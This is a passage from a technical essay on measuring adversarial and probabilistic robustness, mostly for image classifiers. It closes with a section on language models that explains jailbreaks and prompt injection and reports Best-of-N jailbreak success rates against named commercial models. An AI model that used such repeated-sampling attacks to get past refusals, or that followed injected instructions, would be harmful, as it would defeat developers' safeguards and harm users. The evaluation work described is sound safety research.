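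The CVaR network's accuracy is 41.79% under 10 steps of PGD and 33.45% under 20, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reduces it to zero. Gradient masking is a likely cause. The CVaR network for CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs, shows the same pattern, with 20.11% accuracy under PGD and 0.01% under Carlini–Wagner.

### Which images count

The attack columns cover every test image, but the noise columns cover only the images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The PGD-trained network misclassifies 16% of clean images, and its 99.63% figure excludes all of them. These are probably hard images that the network would often misclassify under noise, so excluding them inflates its score.

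Zhang and colleagues defend the exclusion by quoting another paper, which holds that the robustness of a wrongly classified sample "should be 0". That is a good reason to keep such an image in the count with a score of zero, which is not what excluding it does. Multiplying each noise figure by the network's clean accuracy puts these images back with a score of zero. (The true shares are slightly higher, because noise occasionally corrects an error.) Here are the results for uniform noise, including a network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise:

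| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At radius 0.03, the ordinary network is now nine points ahead of the PGD-trained one. Training on Gaussian noise does better than PGD training at the first three radii and equally well at 0.12. KL-PGD overtakes Gaussian training only at 0.12, nearly four times the radius used in training. Adversarial training does better when the test noise is Gaussian, which causes more errors at the same nominal radius. The PGD-trained network then trails the Gaussian-trained one at the two smaller radii but leads it by about one point at 0.10 and eleven at 0.12.

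The effect is larger on harder datasets, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more. On CIFAR-100, TRADES has a probabilistic robustness of 99.08% at radius 0.03, compared with 97.09% for training on uniform noise. Over all test images, TRADES gets 59.1% and noise training gets 72.7%. On ImageNet-50, a set of full-sized photographs in 50 classes, the ordinary network beats every adversarially trained one at all four radii over all test images. At radius 0.12, it gets 69.9% and the best adversarially trained network gets 64.9%.

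Both denominators are valid. The share over correctly classified images isolates the damage that noise does, and the share over all images is closer to what a user would experience. But comparing two networks on different sets of images isn't a fair test, so an evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of noise can use only the images that both networks classify correctly.

### Between the average and the worst case

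Besides the average, PRBench reports what it calls ProbAcc, the share of images whose failure probability is no higher than a tolerance $\rho$:

$$A(\rho) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[p_{\text{fail}}(x_i) \le \rho\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of correctly classified images. The two-input network with $c = 1.9$ has a failure probability of 2.56%, so on a test set of that one input it scores 100% at a tolerance of 5% and 0% at a tolerance of 1%. With a tolerance of zero, the measure becomes robust accuracy among these images, apart from failures that have no volume.

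| Tolerance, radius 0.03 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.04% | 93.48% | 89.82% |
| Uniform noise | 97.78% | 97.02% | 94.90% |
| CVaR | 96.63% | 95.49% | 92.56% |
| PGD | 99.05% | 98.73% | 98.01% |

At least three-fifths of the ordinary network's failures come from about a tenth of the images. On the other 90% or so, it fails on at most 1% of draws, so those images contribute at most 0.9 percentage points to its average failure probability of 2.36%.

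As the tolerance falls from 1% to zero, the ordinary network's score drops from 89.82% to 0%. PRBench can't show where in that range the drop happens, because 100 draws are too few to measure a failure probability much below 1% and barely enough to measure one of 1%. At the 1% tolerance, an image passes if it fails on at most one of the 100 draws, so an image with a true failure probability of 2% passes 40% of the time. Multi-level splitting could measure failure probabilities below 1%.

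A tolerance treats a failure probability of 1.1% and one of 60% alike. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, avoids this by averaging the loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the perturbations:

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\left[\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - \alpha,\, 0)\right]\right].$$

Here $L$ is the loss at a random perturbation. The minimum occurs where $\alpha$ is the loss that only a share $\rho$ of perturbations exceed, and the second term adds the average excess above it. With $\rho = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\rho$ shrinks to zero it approaches the worst case. Taking the negative margin as the loss, the two-input network with $c = 1.9$ gives:

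| Worst share of the square | Average margin there |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 5% | −0.003 |
| 1% | −0.08 |
| the single worst point | −0.1 |

If the average margin over the worst 10% is positive, the failure probability must be below 10%, because otherwise every point in that 10% would be a failure. The reverse doesn't hold. Here only 2.56% of the square fails, but the average margin over the worst 5% is slightly negative. A CVaR test is therefore stricter than a tolerance test with the same $\rho$.

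Robey and colleagues proposed CVaR as a training loss in 2022. It lets the trainer choose any point between average and worst-case training. In PRBench, however, it does worse than training with uniform noise, both on clean accuracy and under noise at every radius. It also takes 61 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 3 for uniform noise.

High dimension probably explains much of this. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, the worst of 20 random perturbations typically lowers the margin by about 1.9 standard deviations, while an attack can lower it by 96 standard deviations. With so few draws, CVaR training is close to average-case training, however small $\rho$ is.

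### Adversarial sparsity

Another measure, adversarial sparsity, uses an attack but limits where it can search. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, define it as how large a randomly placed search region must typically be before an attack finds a failure in it. They consider only perturbations that use the full radius.

For L-infinity changes, the procedure for one image is:

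1. Pick a random corner of the ball, so that every input value moves up or down by the full radius.
2. Put the input values in a random order.
3. Let PGD alter the perturbation of only the first $m$ values and leave the rest fixed.
4. Find the smallest $m$ for which PGD causes an error, by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.
5. Average this $m$ over 100 random corners and orders.

For L2 changes, the search region is a cone around a random direction, and sparsity is the average angle, in radians, at which PGD first succeeds. In both cases, a higher number means that the attacker needs a larger search region to succeed.

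In the linear model with 3,072 inputs and a margin of $160e$, a random corner leaves the margin at about $160e$ on average. Among any $m$ values, about half already lower the margin, and reversing each of the others lowers it by $2e$. An attacker who controls $m$ values can therefore lower the margin by about $me$. The sparsity, which is the number of values the attacker must control to bring the margin to zero, is about 160.

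Olivier and Raj present sparsity as an indication of how many perturbations cause errors. They prove that if $k$ failing corners are scattered at random over an $n$-dimensional ball, sparsity is at most about $n - \log_2 k + 1.6$, so halving the number of failures raises this limit by about one. But failures are not scattered at random when the boundary is flat. In the linear model, about one corner in 500 fails, which would limit sparsity to at most 11 if the formula applied. The actual sparsity is 160, because the failing corners all lie on one side of the ball and a small search region around a random corner rarely reaches that side. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that sparsity can mislead when failures cluster in this way. It is safer to read sparsity as a measure of how much control an attacker needs than as a count of failures.

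Sparsity can separate models that all have 0% accuracy under attack. Olivier and Raj tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with defences that process the image before the model classifies it. Strong attacks had broken these defences long before.

| Defence | No attack | L-infinity sparsity | L2 sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 56.8 | 0.180 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 80.9 | 0.161 |
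| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 60.1 | 0.178 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 77.7 | 0.147 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 74.5% | 86.6 | 0.174 |

JPEG compression and spatial smoothing force an L-infinity attacker to control more than 20 additional input values, which suggests that they remove some failures. But they also reduce clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points and lower the L2 sparsity. The protection is slight compared with that of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which reaches an L-infinity sparsity of 277.

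Even this slight protection might be partly an artifact of gradient masking. If PGD misses a failure in a search region, the procedure enlarges the region and overestimates sparsity, so masking inflates sparsity as it does accuracy under attack. Olivier and Raj guarded against this by computing gradients through smooth or simplified versions of the defences. The L2 figures are mild evidence against masking, which should have raised them too.

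Among adversarially trained networks, sparsity and accuracy under attack often point in opposite directions. Olivier and Raj report sparsity only over the images that an attack can break:

| Network, L-infinity radius 8/255 | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity of the remaining images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Mądry and colleagues' method | 47.19% | 277 |
| ResNet-18, Sehwag and colleagues | 52.08% | 231 |
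| ResNet-18, Rade and Moosavi | 57.5% | 209 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | 65.83% | 202 |

A network with higher accuracy can have a lower average sparsity without being more fragile on any particular image. Suppose a network is vulnerable on three images with sparsities of 300, 200 and 100, an average of 200. A better network resists every attack on the first image and is unchanged on the other two. Its average falls to 150 because the first image is no longer counted. Olivier and Raj likewise suggest that improvements in training mostly fix images that were already nearly robust. Average sparsity makes a network look less robust by leaving out its easiest images, the opposite of the bias in PRBench's noise figures, which leave out the hardest. Comparing sparsity on a common set of vulnerable images would remove the problem.

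Sparsity is more useful at radii where two networks have nearly the same accuracy under attack. At large L2 radii, an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one both have close to 0% accuracy under attack, but the adversarially trained one has more than five times the sparsity.

### Whether adversarial training is enough

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize from their results that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already provides it. They call this hypothesis bold and want others to test it, and they don't consider such methods obsolete.

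The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the results under heavy noise. At radius 0.12 on CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network withstands 94.85% of uniform perturbations of the images that it classifies correctly, and the network trained on uniform noise withstands 70.48%. Adversarially trained networks are also robust to Gaussian and Laplace noise, which they weren't trained on. Adversarial training is the only approach here that gives any real resistance to attacks, and networks trained on noise remain at or near 0% under AutoAttack.

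PGD training lowers clean accuracy, which weakens the case for it. When all test images are counted, PGD training on CIFAR-10 is worse than no special training at radius 0.03 and no better than Gaussian noise training at any of the four radii. It also takes 30 seconds per pass through the data instead of 3. If the only threat is mild random noise, PRBench's figures support training on noise.

Adversarial training also generalises less well. PRBench measures this as the score on training images minus the score on test images. For the PGD-trained network, the gap is 25 points in accuracy under PGD and 11.4 points in the score under noise at radius 0.03. For uniform noise training, the gap under noise is 4.83 points. At radius 0.08, however, uniform noise training has a gap of 6.24 points and one form of adversarial training has 5.93, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that noise-based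 methods always have the smaller gap. The gap under attack is uninformative for networks that score about 0% on both training and test images.

The gaps between training and test noise scores also can't use the same denominator as the published noise scores, because adding the ordinary network's gap of 6.24 points to its test score of 97.64% would give a training score above 100%. The gaps probably cover all images, in which case they partly reflect the difference in clean accuracy between training and test images.

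A newer method tests the hypothesis more directly. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, set out to improve probabilistic robustness by modifying adversarial training. Zhao and Khastgir had also worked on PRBench. Their starting point is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they express through the divergence between two probability distributions. Their appendix shows that it reduces to something simpler. Whenever the model errs, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The average loss in noise is therefore at least 0.693 times the failure probability, and

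$$p_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\ln 2}.$$

For example, an average loss of 0.069 in noise guarantees a probabilistic robustness of at least 90%. Taken literally, the bound supports minimising the average loss in noise, which ordinary noise training does.

The practical algorithm is closer to adversarial training. It generates each training image with 100 noisy gradient steps that raise the loss while keeping the image near the original. It then weights the image in proportion to $e^{-0.001L}$, where $L$ is the loss, so that extreme cases count for less. However, increasing the loss by 10 lowers the weight by only 1%.

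The table compares the method with PGD training and CLP, another form of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Training | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.15 | Noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 44.94% | 95.26% | 87.72% | 77.03% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 43.34% | 95.37% | 88.47% | 78.77% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 30.51% | 95.53% | 89.26% | 80.62% |

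Compared with PGD training, the new method scores 0.3 to 3.6 points higher under noise but 13 to 14 points lower under attack. The loss under attack may be larger with AutoAttack, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir did not run. They used noise radii three to six times the attack radius and reported no results for noise at 8/255, where PRBench's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks already exceed 99% and have little room to improve.

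The gains are bigger on CIFAR-100. At a noise radius of 0.2, a ResNet-18 scores 59.78% with the new method, 56.24% with TRADES and 46.90% with PGD training. Some CIFAR-10 scores exceed the clean accuracy, which suggests that they again cover only correctly classified images. If so, counting all images puts CLP slightly ahead of the new method at 0.1 (79.4% against 78.8%) and slightly behind at 0.2 (65.6% against 66.5%).

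It is also unclear how much the weighting contributes. Removing it lowers the noise score at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% on one CIFAR-100 network, but raises it from 59.78% to 59.83% on another. Weights that differ by about 1% are unlikely to cause a three-point gain. Chance may explain it, since the tables don't show the spread over repeated training runs. Training on one graphics processor takes about seven minutes per pass through CIFAR-10, or nearly twelve hours for the full 100 passes. For heavy noise, these results are largely consistent with the PRBench hypothesis, because existing forms of adversarial training score within a few points of the specialised method and resist attacks much better. Plain noise training is the stronger counterexample, but only when the noise is mild and there is no attacker.

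## Choosing the measure by who supplies the inputs

PRBench's noise-trained networks do well in mild noise and fail almost completely under attack. An engineer choosing between them and adversarially trained networks therefore needs to know whether the inputs will come from a sensor, ordinary users, an attacker who can only send queries, or an attacker with a copy of the model.

### Disturbances from nature and sensors

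When no attacker chooses the inputs, as with raindrops on a camera lens, Mangal and colleagues argue that a worst-case requirement is too strong, because some inputs near a given one are far less likely than others and a failure at a very unlikely one may be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues, who built the sampling tool PRoA, compare this with wireless networks, which lose occasional messages even when all the hardware works. Engineers accept the losses if they are rare enough.

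When no attacker chooses the inputs, the best measure is the probability of failure under a distribution that resembles the real disturbance. Accuracy under attack is far too pessimistic for this case. PRBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 0% accuracy under attack, yet mild noise rarely fools it.

Testing with pixel noise can overestimate a model's robustness, because many natural disturbances lie outside any small ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that people hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, yet for most images this is a large change in every norm. Neither noise in a small ball nor a proof about that ball covers such a shift. Testers can avoid this problem by applying the expected disturbances directly, as PRoA does. The result still depends on which disturbances they include, so a test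 without snow doesn't measure how well the model handles snow.

Failures can also persist. If a car's camera takes 30 frames a second and the model fails on one frame in a million, the model fails about once every nine hours. When failures are independent, the model almost certainly gets the next frame right. But a scratch stays on the lens, so the model may fail on every frame for as long as the car faces the same scene. A test that draws a new disturbance each time measures how often failures occur but not how long they last.

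Carlini and colleagues argue that worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because real randomness is hard to predict. If a powerful adversary can't make the system fail, unforeseen randomness probably won't either. This is a good argument when the disturbances stay inside the ball and the attack was strong. A proof is better because it covers every distribution over the ball.

### Users who stumble on failures

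Users send whatever inputs they have, and with enough users even rare failures happen every day. With failure probability $p$ and $N$ inputs, the expected number of failures is $Np$. At one failure in a million and 5 million inputs a day, that is an average of 5 failures a day, or about 1,800 a year. If failures are independent, fewer than 1 day in 100 passes without one. Whether this rate is acceptable depends on the harm each failure does, which is small for a mislabelled holiday photograph and large for a missed tumour.

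Someone who deliberately sends random inputs to the same system has a chance of

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

of causing at least one failure in $k$ tries. An even chance takes $\ln 2 / p$, or about 693,000 tries. At ten queries a second, this would take 19 hours.

In both calculations $p$ is an average over inputs, so it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model that fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs and never on the rest has the same average failure probability, 0.001, as a model that fails with probability 0.001 on every input. The table shows the share of inputs on which each model fails at least once.

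| Tries per input | Failures on 1% of inputs | Failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

For a given average failure probability and more than one try, this share is highest when every input is equally likely to fail. An attacker who has to break one particular input will usually do better if failures are spread evenly, but one who can choose the input benefits from concentrated failures, because a weak input, once found, fails again about once in ten tries.

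Whether failures are concentrated matters for ordinary users too. A face-recognition lock might work every time for 99 people and reject the hundredth person on one try in ten, which you couldn't tell from the average failure rate alone.

A failure rate measured from past use underestimates future failures once users start sharing inputs that fail. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Anyone can copy such a picture without knowing about machine learning, and those who do are no longer sampling at random.

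### An attacker limited to queries

An attacker who sees the model's scores can learn from every query. For the linear model with 3,072 inputs and a margin of $160e$, the attacker raises one input by $e$ and checks the margin, keeping the change if the margin fell and lowering that input by $e$ instead if it rose. Each query therefore lets the attacker take another $e$ off the margin, and about 160 queries are enough to cause an error. Independent random draws need about 2.4 million queries for an even chance of an error.

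*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real adversary might try random nearby inputs and keep the best one instead of computing gradients. A failure probability from independent draws therefore makes a model look much too safe against this attacker. White-box accuracy makes the model look less safe than it is if the attacker can't obtain it, although adversarial examples made on a similar model may still work. The evaluator should run query attacks with the same number of tries and feedback that the attacker would have.

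If the linear model returned only the winning label, an attacker changing one input at a time would learn nothing until the margin reached zero and the label changed. Label-only attacks can still succeed, but they need far more queries than attacks that can see the model's scores.

The test should also cover the whole system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents three case studies from industry, including one on Facebook's spam detector. The detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Attackers have to get past every layer, and they don't receive an immediate answer. An evaluator who tests only the deep network in the last layer would underestimate the system's protection.

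The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped neither team. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

### An attacker who holds the model

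Attackers can get a copy of a model if its developer publishes it, if it runs on a phone they own, or if they steal it. They can then search for failures without sending the operator any queries. A low failure probability does little to stop them, as Webb and colleagues concede. The fair measure here is robust accuracy, estimated with adaptive attacks and, where possible, a proof.

Ian Goodfellow states the security case in a section of Gilmer and colleagues' paper where he disagrees with his co-authors. He argues that it matters whether a model's errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by different models, and that their volume usually doesn't matter. For instance, the single-step gradient attack produces a set of points with zero volume, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify those points.

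Those who would tolerate some risk reply that worst-case robustness has a price on every ordinary input, while the attack may never come. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this into a break-even calculation. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $A - z$ the robust model's accuracy, and $q$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model errs no more often on attacked inputs than on others. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

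$$(1-q)(1-A) + q = 1 - A + z,$$

which simplifies to $z = qA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

No real robust model resists every attack. On CIFAR-10, PRBench's ordinary network has an accuracy of 94.85% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack, while its PGD-trained network has 83.83% and 46.34%. The PGD-trained network makes fewer errors overall only if

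$$46.34\,q > 11.02\,(1-q),$$

so attackers would have to supply more than 19% of the inputs. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, since 46.34% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for a 2018 defence, which was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure comes from a ten-step attack, so it too may be low.

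The threshold falls quickly if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a system approves a loan it should have refused. An honest borrower might return the money voluntarily, and a court can compel others to, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the PGD-trained network is the better choice once attackers supply more than 0.24% of inputs.

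Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build a robust model, partly because training one can cost 100 to over 1,000 times as much as training an ordinary one. The cost may be much lower, since PGD training in PRBench took ten times as long as training on uniform noise. Their calculation also treats the attack rate as fixed, although attackers are likely to send more attacks once they find a model easy to fool. As a compromise, Goodfellow proposes estimating the real conditions of use, because assuming that attackers are never present or always present is usually unrealistic.

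### Does the ball describe a real attack?

Even an attacker who holds the model may have no reason to stay inside a perturbation ball. Gilmer and colleagues group attackers by what actually limits them:

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make no noticeable change to a given input | none found |
| Preserve the content of a given input | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
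| Produce an input that looks ordinary | getting a disguised face past a camera and guards |
| Include particular content | sending spam or working malware |
| Nothing in particular | unlocking a stolen phone |

The usual ball best fits the first row, the only one for which they found no convincing example. People who watch an illegal boxing stream don't mind obvious cropping. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance.

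Researchers often motivate their work with the example of someone altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could simply knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either would work in any light and from any angle, without any knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Carlini and colleagues add that few people have a financial reason to make self-driving cars crash.

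A network that is robust inside a perturbation ball can still be easy to fool outside it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network keeps nearly 90% accuracy under strong attacks in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, by any amount, while the digits stayed easy to read. Trying random lines across the image also fooled the network, with a median of six queries.

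An attacker may send unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. PRBench's PGD-trained network misclassifies 16.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the attack takes about six images on average. It takes about 19 against the ordinary network, so adversarial training makes the model roughly three times easier to fool this way.

Carlini and colleagues agree that robustness in a ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks. They still think ball robustness is worth studying, because a model that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat model. This argument holds if real attackers can make every change the ball allows, as they can when they upload an image file. It is less convincing for malware, which must still run after it is changed, or for network traffic, whose features constrain each other. A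 point in the ball where the model fails may not correspond to any working program or possible traffic.

### What attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found low-effort tricks that have been known for decades.

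*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same case as evidence that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques and describes the 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector. The original slides say only that the detector was uncertain about them, so the case doesn't show how many evaded it.

This sample would also miss the most successful gradient attacks. If an attack made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, nobody would have sent the page to an expert, because experts saw only the pages that left the detector uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

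Later studies have found many evasions that need no gradients. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands, using 451,514 real phishing pages. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the curated datasets in earlier work. They analysed 6,000 failures by hand and found pages with no logo, pages with no login form, and a Facebook imitation with the name in capital letters. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since one detector, PhishZoo, caught 78.25% of phishing pages but also flagged 93.2% of legitimate ones.

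Other attackers stop the detector from seeing the page. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* covers 1,551 malicious messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. To study them, the researchers had to build a tool that could get past checks that hide phishing pages from automated visitors. No test of small pixel changes would have revealed this weakness. The sample is also incomplete, because it contains only messages that employees noticed and reported.

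The evidence for network intrusion is thinner. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than new data. It argues that real attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model.

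Researchers draw different conclusions from the rarity of observed gradient attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues consider a test against attackers who don't know about the defence a bare minimum that provides little evidence about future attacks. A spam filter can be useful even if an expert could defeat it, but its developers should claim only that it stops the attacks they tested. The most direct evidence for that claim is the filter's performance on recent, real attacks.

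### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

A proof settles whether a better attack exists in the ball, but doubts about the choice of ball remain. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within some distance of an input, and that answer may be wrong. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every input would be certified at every input.

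Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set because it counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly. But a deployed system has no correct labels to compare its predictions with, and the input it receives may already be an adversarial example.

The certificate still helps if the attacker can't move the input farther than the certified radius. Suppose the attacker can move it by at most 1, and the operator acts only on answers with a certified radius of at least 1. The original input then lies inside the certified ball around the altered one, so the model gives both the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. An attacker who can move the input by 3 may push it so far into the wrong class that the wrong answer gets a certified radius of 1.

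Certificates also cover some norms much better than others. An L-infinity certificate at radius 8/255 doesn't cover a change of 9/255 to a single pixel, even though this change is tiny in L2 distance. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees the certificates can skip the areas known to contain no adversarial examples. They recommend showing the certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

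Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they think the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections. They don't support this prediction with cases of operators who did so. Their technical points are stronger, and apply to any certificate whose norm and radius don't match the real attacker.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

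| Claim | Evidence it needs | Details to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely fails under natural disturbances | Random draws from a realistic model of the disturbance | Distribution, number of draws and failures, confidence interval, treatment of clean errors |
| Users will rarely meet failures | Failure rate on a sample of real use, multiplied by the volume | Source and date of the inputs, inputs per day, share of inputs above the tolerance |
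| An attacker with $k$ queries rarely succeeds | Adaptive query attacks on the whole system | $k$, the feedback available, allowed changes, whether the attacker chooses the input |
| An attacker who holds the model rarely succeeds | Several adaptive white-box attacks, combined image by image, and a proof where possible | Norm, radius, losses, steps, restarts, failed attacks, code and model |
| No change in the ball causes an error | A verifier's proof for correctly classified inputs | Norm, radius, time limit, timeouts, arithmetic, chance of a wrong certificate |
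| The model is not robust at a given input | One counterexample that anyone can check | The altered input, its distance from the original, the exact model version |
| The system stops current attackers | Results on recent real attacks | Collection dates, how the samples came to light, false-alarm rate |
| One model is more robust than another | The same measure on the same images, with attacks adapted to each model | Clean accuracy, denominator, spread over repeated training runs |

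## Language models: repeated sampling, optimised prompts and the lack of proofs

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions to make a poisonous gas. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for the user. The attacker may want the model to leak data or delete a file.

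Evaluators test both kinds of attack by searching and by sampling, as they do with image classifiers. But text has no natural perturbation ball, and the same prompt can produce different replies, so they have to define the success rate differently.

### Attempts and judges

Limiting an attacker to small changes to the original input makes sense for images because nearby images look the same to a person. With prompts, changing one word can reverse the meaning, and the same request can be written in entirely different words. A jailbreaker also has no original text to stay close to. Threat models for language models therefore usually limit the attacker's number of tries or computing power instead of the size of the change.

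Replies vary because the model gives every possible next token a probability and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much these picks vary. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so a test at that setting shows only one of the replies that users might get.

Let $J(o) = 1$ if a judge decides that reply $o$ is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of this for a given prompt $x$ its elicitation probability:

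$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim \text{model}(x)}\left[J(o) = 1\right].$$

As with random inputs to an image classifier, the probability of at least one failure in $k$ independent attempts is $1 - (1 - p(x))^k$. For a set of test tasks, the success rate at $k$ attempts is the expected share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts works, so a published rate means little unless $k is also reported.

The judge may be a person or another language model. Some evaluators count any reply that contains relevant information as a successful attack, while others count a willing reply even if its instructions wouldn't work. Prompt injection tests are often easier to judge, because a program can check whether the model did what the injected prompt asked, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

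### Success after thousands of tries

One simple attack repeats a request with random surface changes, such as altered capitalisation, until a reply is harmful or the tries run out. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes, to 41% within 100 altered tries and to 78% within 10,000. Within 10,000 tries, the rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all three models, so how success grows with the number of tries is now more informative than the rates themselves.

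If every request had the same chance of success per try, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply more than 99% after 1,000. The actual rate rises much more slowly because the requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, so most later tries go to the hard ones. The same effect occurs in an image classifier when failures are concentrated on a few inputs.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate $S$ after $N$ tries with a power law,

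$$-\ln S(N) = a N^{-b}.$$

A curve of this form fitted to the two Claude figures has $b = 0.28$ and gives success rates of 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. To test such forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the rate after 10,000, or 7,200 for images and sound. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points and were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

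*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries $N$, the share of requests still unbroken then shrinks roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means that more requests are very hard to break. With $\alpha = 0.3$, ten times as many tries halve the unbroken share. From 100 samples, the paper's method predicted success after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66, against 12.04 for the baseline.

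Neither curve is a general law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and attributes the faster growth others had seen at very large $N$ to the limited size of the test sets. Once only the hardest request in a set of 159 remains unbroken, the chance that it resists every further try falls exponentially with the number of tries, whatever the curve looked like before. A forecast far beyond the tested number of tries therefore depends on requests that may not be in the test set.

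A prompt that succeeds once may not succeed reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. Even so, with 500 tries, text requests with randomly altered wording succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as unaltered ones on the three models they compared.

### False alarms grow with the number of tries

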